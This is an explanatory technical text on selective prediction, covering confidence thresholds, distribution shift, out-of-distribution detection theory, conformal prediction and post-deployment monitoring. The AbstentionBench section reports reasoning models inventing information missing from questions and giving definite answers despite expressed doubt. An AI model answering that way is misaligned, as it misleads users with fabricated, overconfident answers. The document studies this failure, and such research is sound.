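This is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a short proof. The total loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the others, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimises the total. With $c = 0.1$, the system should answer when the most likely class has a probability above 90%. With two classes and $c$ above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for language models gives the same threshold, with $t = 1 - c$.

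Chow's rule needs probabilities that fall on the correct side of the threshold. If $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But miscalibration can move a probability across the threshold. In the earlier two-class example of dataset shift, confidence was 88% and accuracy was 70%. At the same $c$, the rule accepts every answer, at an average cost of 0.30, although abstaining would cost only 0.20. The temperature fitted on clean data lowers the confidence to 86.4%, so the system still answers.

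### Choosing the threshold from data

Engineers don't need calibrated probabilities if they choose the threshold using labelled examples. They sort held-out examples by score and lower the threshold until the error rate among accepted answers reaches their limit. Only the order of the scores matters, so the score can be a distance or any other number. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) stresses that good ranking and good calibration are independent. For example, no threshold can improve the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every answer the same confidence.

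A low error rate on a few examples may be luck. If a fixed threshold accepts 50 held-out examples and one is wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 9.1%. With 10 errors among 500, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit is 3.4%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes choosing the most permissive threshold whose upper limit stays within the target error rate.

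These limits hold only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Jaeger and colleagues used a similar method on CIFAR-100 to keep the risk below 15%. The thresholds worked on new images from the same dataset, but the guarantees began to fail when the researchers corrupted the images.

### When unfamiliar inputs arrive

The error rate among answers that pass a confidence threshold can rise even when the classifier performs exactly as before on familiar inputs. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of familiar inputs, and 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Then the traffic changes so that 20% of inputs belong to none of the classes, and 40% of these pass the threshold. Of 1,000 inputs, 800 are familiar. The system accepts 640 of them and gets about 13 wrong. It also accepts 80 of the 200 unfamiliar inputs and gets all 80 wrong. The error rate among accepted answers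 rises from 2% to about 12.9% (93 out of 720).

If $u$ is the unfamiliar share of the traffic, $b$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass, $a$ the coverage on familiar inputs and $r$ the risk on them, then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{(1-u)\,a\,r + u\,b}{(1-u)\,a + u\,b}$$

With $a = 80\%$ and $r = 2\%$, this gives:

| Unfamiliar share of traffic | Unfamiliar inputs that pass | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
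|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 80% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 78% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 66% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 72% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 21.6% |

In Müller and Hein's tests of ImageNet models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 52.7% of unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, if 20% of incoming images were unfamiliar, they would make up 12.2% of the accepted images.

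### Repairs that change the ranking

Temperature scaling cannot help a confidence threshold separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones in a two-class network. If the logits differ by $s$, the confidence is $\sigma(|s|/T)$, which rises with $|s|$ for any $T$, so changing $T$ does not change the order of inputs by confidence. Once engineers adjust the threshold to restore the original coverage, the system accepts the same inputs as before, including the unfamiliar ones.

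With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how some inputs rank by confidence. At $T = 1$, the logits (3, 1, −5) give a confidence of 88.0%, just below the 88.2% for (2.7, 0, 0). At $T = 2$, the first gives 72.1% and the second 65.9%. This reordering depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, which may have nothing to do with how familiar the input is.

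A measure of uncertainty that varies with the input can usefully change how inputs rank by confidence. In the earlier two-feature example, the last-layer Laplace approximation lowered two confidences of 90% to 89.6% and 66%, so a threshold of 80% now accepts only the familiar input. Ensembles and distance-aware models can also change the ranking.

### Right answers to unfamiliar questions

Rejecting every unfamiliar input would avoid the errors in the traffic example, but models often get such inputs right. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly. On five other question datasets, its accuracy ranged from 18% to 48% and averaged 39%, so abstaining on all of those questions would have discarded many correct answers.

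The researchers then tested BERT on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and one of the other datasets. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, BERT answered about 80% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only about 45% of those from the other datasets. A single threshold applied to both groups therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones.

They therefore trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from one unfamiliar dataset, and the test used a different unfamiliar dataset. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of datasets.

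| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, with BERT also trained on unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Calibrator trained on both, with 30 dropout passes | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

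The last row shows the best result any score could achieve with this model. BERT answered 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly, so at 80% accuracy it can cover at most $59.9/0.8 = 74.9\%$ of them.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would do worse than the calibrator if the system abstained on everything it detected. The system would then answer only the SQuAD questions, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. The calibrator reached 56.1% coverage at nearly the same accuracy because it also accepted unfamiliar questions that BERT was likely to get right.

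Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs reduced its coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.7%, and removing BERT's probabilities instead reduced it to 24.6%. Passage lengths differ greatly between datasets, so length probably served as a crude measure of familiarity. The calibrator had almost no advantage over softmax confidence when all the test questions came from SQuAD or all came from the other dataset, so the main difficulty was ranking questions from one dataset against questions from the other.

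### Softmax confidence and specialised scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen confidence scores on six image datasets, including stained tissue, wildlife and house numbers. The tests covered familiar images, corrupted images, new hospitals and locations, new subgroups of familiar classes, and entirely new classes. Their main measure was selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect, but it can't improve its score on this measure that way.

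No specialised score beat softmax confidence across this range, with or without averaging over dropout passes. The table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes. Both scores come from a pre-trained vision transformer, and lower values are better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
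|---|---|---|
| Wildlife from other locations | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with small ImageNet photographs | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance helped with only some of the new classes, and only slightly. It did worse on images from familiar classes, because many images with unusual features still received the right label. Postels and colleagues found the same weakness in scores based on feature density.

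The ranking by softmax confidence also depended on numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, also reduces this rounding, so it can improve a ranking for purely numerical reasons.

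Recent studies suggest that thresholds still help less as the shift grows:

- *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that mark names in financial text. Keeping the 40% of sentences with the highest scores cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2% on familiar text. On moderately different text, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score found a usefully large set without errors.
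- *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that rejecting the least certain 1% to 15% of predictions could meaningfully improve text classification on familiar data, but that the gains shrank and became less stable on shifted data.
- Lehmann and colleagues rejected the least confident 10% of predictions on satellite images. As the clouds, noise or blur became more severe, the gain in accuracy fell to zero, and for the most overconfident encoders it turned negative.

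A confidence threshold has limited use when most answers are wrong, even if every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one. If only 5% of answers are right, the system can answer at most 5% of inputs without making an error.

### Questions that have no answer

Language models also receive questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Even complete knowledge of the drug wouldn't be enough to work out the correct dose.

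Confidence thresholds are poorly suited to identifying questions that a passage does not answer. When Kamath and colleagues tried this on SQuAD, softmax confidence scored 53.1% and the calibrator 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common outcome. The unanswerable questions looked very similar to the answerable ones.

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer, and questions about events after a model's training. It tested 20 models from 2025 and earlier and measured the share of these questions on which each model declined to give a definite answer. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset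 with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on the average.

Training models to reason step by step made them abstain less. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were based on. The reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the question, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both the reasoning models and the chat models.

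Rewarding models for correct answers may bias them towards giving definite answers rather than abstaining. Across checkpoints from one model's post-training, abstention fell during the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Newer models show similar behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and chat versions of open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to their performance on answerable tasks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models photographs with instructions for a robot and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. On average, the six models it tested abstained on 41.3% of instructions about a missing object, but on 2.6% of instructions that could refer to several objects.

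*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applied a threshold to the confidence that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 stated in their responses to questions about images and documents. No method it tested, including this one, closed as much as half the gap between the models and human experts, though the paper estimated the human level rather than measuring it.

These results don't conflict with the recent gains on AA-Omniscience. That benchmark tests whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact, while AbstentionBench mostly tests whether it detects a problem with the question.

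### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without calibrated probabilities. Instead of one class, it outputs a set of classes $C(X)$ that contains the true class $Y$ with a chosen probability:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

A simple version scores each class as 1 minus its softmax probability. Engineers calculate the correct class's score for each of $n$ labelled examples. For a new input, they include in the prediction set every class whose score is no higher than the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of those $n$ scores. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.

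The proof assumes that the examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new input's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties, so it falls within the cutoff with at least 90% probability. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the sets it produces are larger. A system can abstain whenever the set contains more than one class.

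Unfamiliar inputs break this assumption. If 20% of inputs belong to none of the classes, their sets can never contain the right class. Even if the guarantee holds at exactly 90% for the familiar inputs, only 72% of all sets contain the right class. An unfamiliar input with very high softmax confidence gets a set with a single class, so the system answers instead of abstaining.

Even when the data are exchangeable, conformal abstention limits only the probability that a system gives a wrong answer to a random input, not its selective risk, which is the error rate among its answers (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). A system that answers 10% of inputs and gets half of them wrong gives a wrong answer to only 5% of all inputs, but its selective risk is 50%. Choosing a threshold to keep selective risk below a limit avoids this problem, but it also depends on the distribution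 staying the same.

### Why familiar data alone cannot guarantee detection

A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would still need such assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They consider algorithms that train only on familiar data and must assign familiar inputs to their classes and reject all others. They call the problem learnable if an algorithm's expected loss approaches the best possible for the available classifiers as the training data grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

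One obstacle is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap, so some inputs could have come from either. The best classifier accepts such inputs if unfamiliar inputs are rare and rejects them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and no algorithm can make the best choice in both. Fang and colleagues use this argument to prove that detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable over all distributions, except in the trivial case where the available classifiers all reject the same inputs.

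Ruling out overlap is not enough. The problem remains unlearnable for separate distributions if the available classifiers meet three conditions:

1. For every input, at least one classifier rejects it.
2. There is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept.
3. Their VC dimension is finite. This is the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

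Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, out-of-distribution detection over all separate distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is harder in this sense than ordinary classification, which a finite VC dimension normally makes learnable.

The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a detector that works for a particular application. Detection is learnable if inputs are bounded, there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each distribution a single classifier can be nearly optimal on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learnability, which lets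 the required sample size vary from case to case.

### Combining confidence with familiarity

Since neither confidence nor familiarity alone identifies all errors, a system can combine them. Let $f$ be the probability that an input is familiar. Let $p_{\text{fam}}$ and $p_{\text{unf}}$ be the probabilities that the answer is right in each case, given the network's confidence. Then

$$P(\text{right}) = f\,p_{\text{fam}} + (1 - f)\,p_{\text{unf}}$$

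By Kamath and colleagues' figures, an answer with a softmax confidence of 0.6 has an 80% chance of being right if the question is familiar ($p_{\text{fam}} = 0.80$) and a 45% chance if it is unfamiliar ($p_{\text{unf}} = 0.45$). At that confidence, a question that is 90% likely to be familiar has a 76.5% chance of a right answer, and one that is 10% likely to be familiar has a 48.5% chance. If unfamiliar inputs belong to no class, every answer to them is wrong, so $p_{\text{unf}}$ is zero and the chance of a right answer is $f\,p_{\text{fam}}$, where $f$ is the probability that the input is familiar. An input with $p_{\text{fam}} = 0.99$ and $f = 0.6$ then has only a 59% chance of a right answer.

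The probability $f$ that an input is familiar depends on the traffic as well as the input. Suppose an input's familiarity score is ten times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones. If 20% of traffic is unfamiliar, the odds that the input is familiar are $4 \times 10 = 40$ to 1, so $f$ is 97.6%. If 80% of traffic is unfamiliar, the odds are $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ to 1, so $f$ is 71%.

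Heng and Soh (2025), as summarised in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), show that the best rule accepts an input when it is sufficiently more typical of inputs the model answers correctly than of those it answers incorrectly. They also found that scores combining distance from the training data with the logits made selective prediction more robust under distribution shift.

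*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines softmax scores with the energy of the logits, which is lower when the logits are larger. In one example, the network gave two CIFAR-100 images softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The two images' negative energies, 32.5 and 14.1, were much further apart. Adjusting the conformal scores with energy generally made the prediction sets smaller on familiar data while keeping the coverage guarantee.

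However, energy is not always a reliable measure of familiarity. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so this loss doesn't force energy to follow the density of the training data. In a ReLU network, negative energy can also rise with distance from the data, which makes distant inputs appear more familiar. For the small two-class network along the direction $(1, 1)$, it rises from 2.1 at $a = 1$ to 8.0 at $a = 30$ and 29.0 at $a = 100$.

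### Monitoring after deployment

Engineers can monitor coverage without labels. In the traffic example, coverage falls from 80% to 72%. With 1,000 inputs, this drop would be easy to detect, because chance alone would typically change coverage by only about 1.3 points. But if 80% of the unfamiliar inputs pass the threshold, coverage stays at 80% while the error rate rises to 21.6%, so monitoring coverage would miss the more harmful change.

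The full distribution of confidence contains more information than coverage, but it can also miss a shift. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that the shifts they tested could not be detected from the models' confidence. Monitoring the features may not help either, because some of their least calibrated encoders had features that barely changed under cloud.

Checking a random sample of accepted answers measures the error rate directly. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 2%, this gives a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. At an error rate of 12.9%, it misses the problem less than 1% of the time. This method works whatever the cause of the errors, but someone must be able to determine the right answers, and the system keeps making errors until the check is complete.

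Engineers can test how a threshold handles some changes before deployment by removing evidence from the inputs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* gave Google's Gemini a third as many frames from each video. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly, though raising the threshold still reduced its error rate. A fixed threshold would therefore have accepted nearly as many answers, even though they were based on much less evidence.

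Once monitoring has produced labelled examples of the new inputs, engineers can use them to adjust the threshold or retrain the model. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, training BERT itself on 2,000 questions from the new dataset gave an average selective risk of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% from training the calibrator on such questions.
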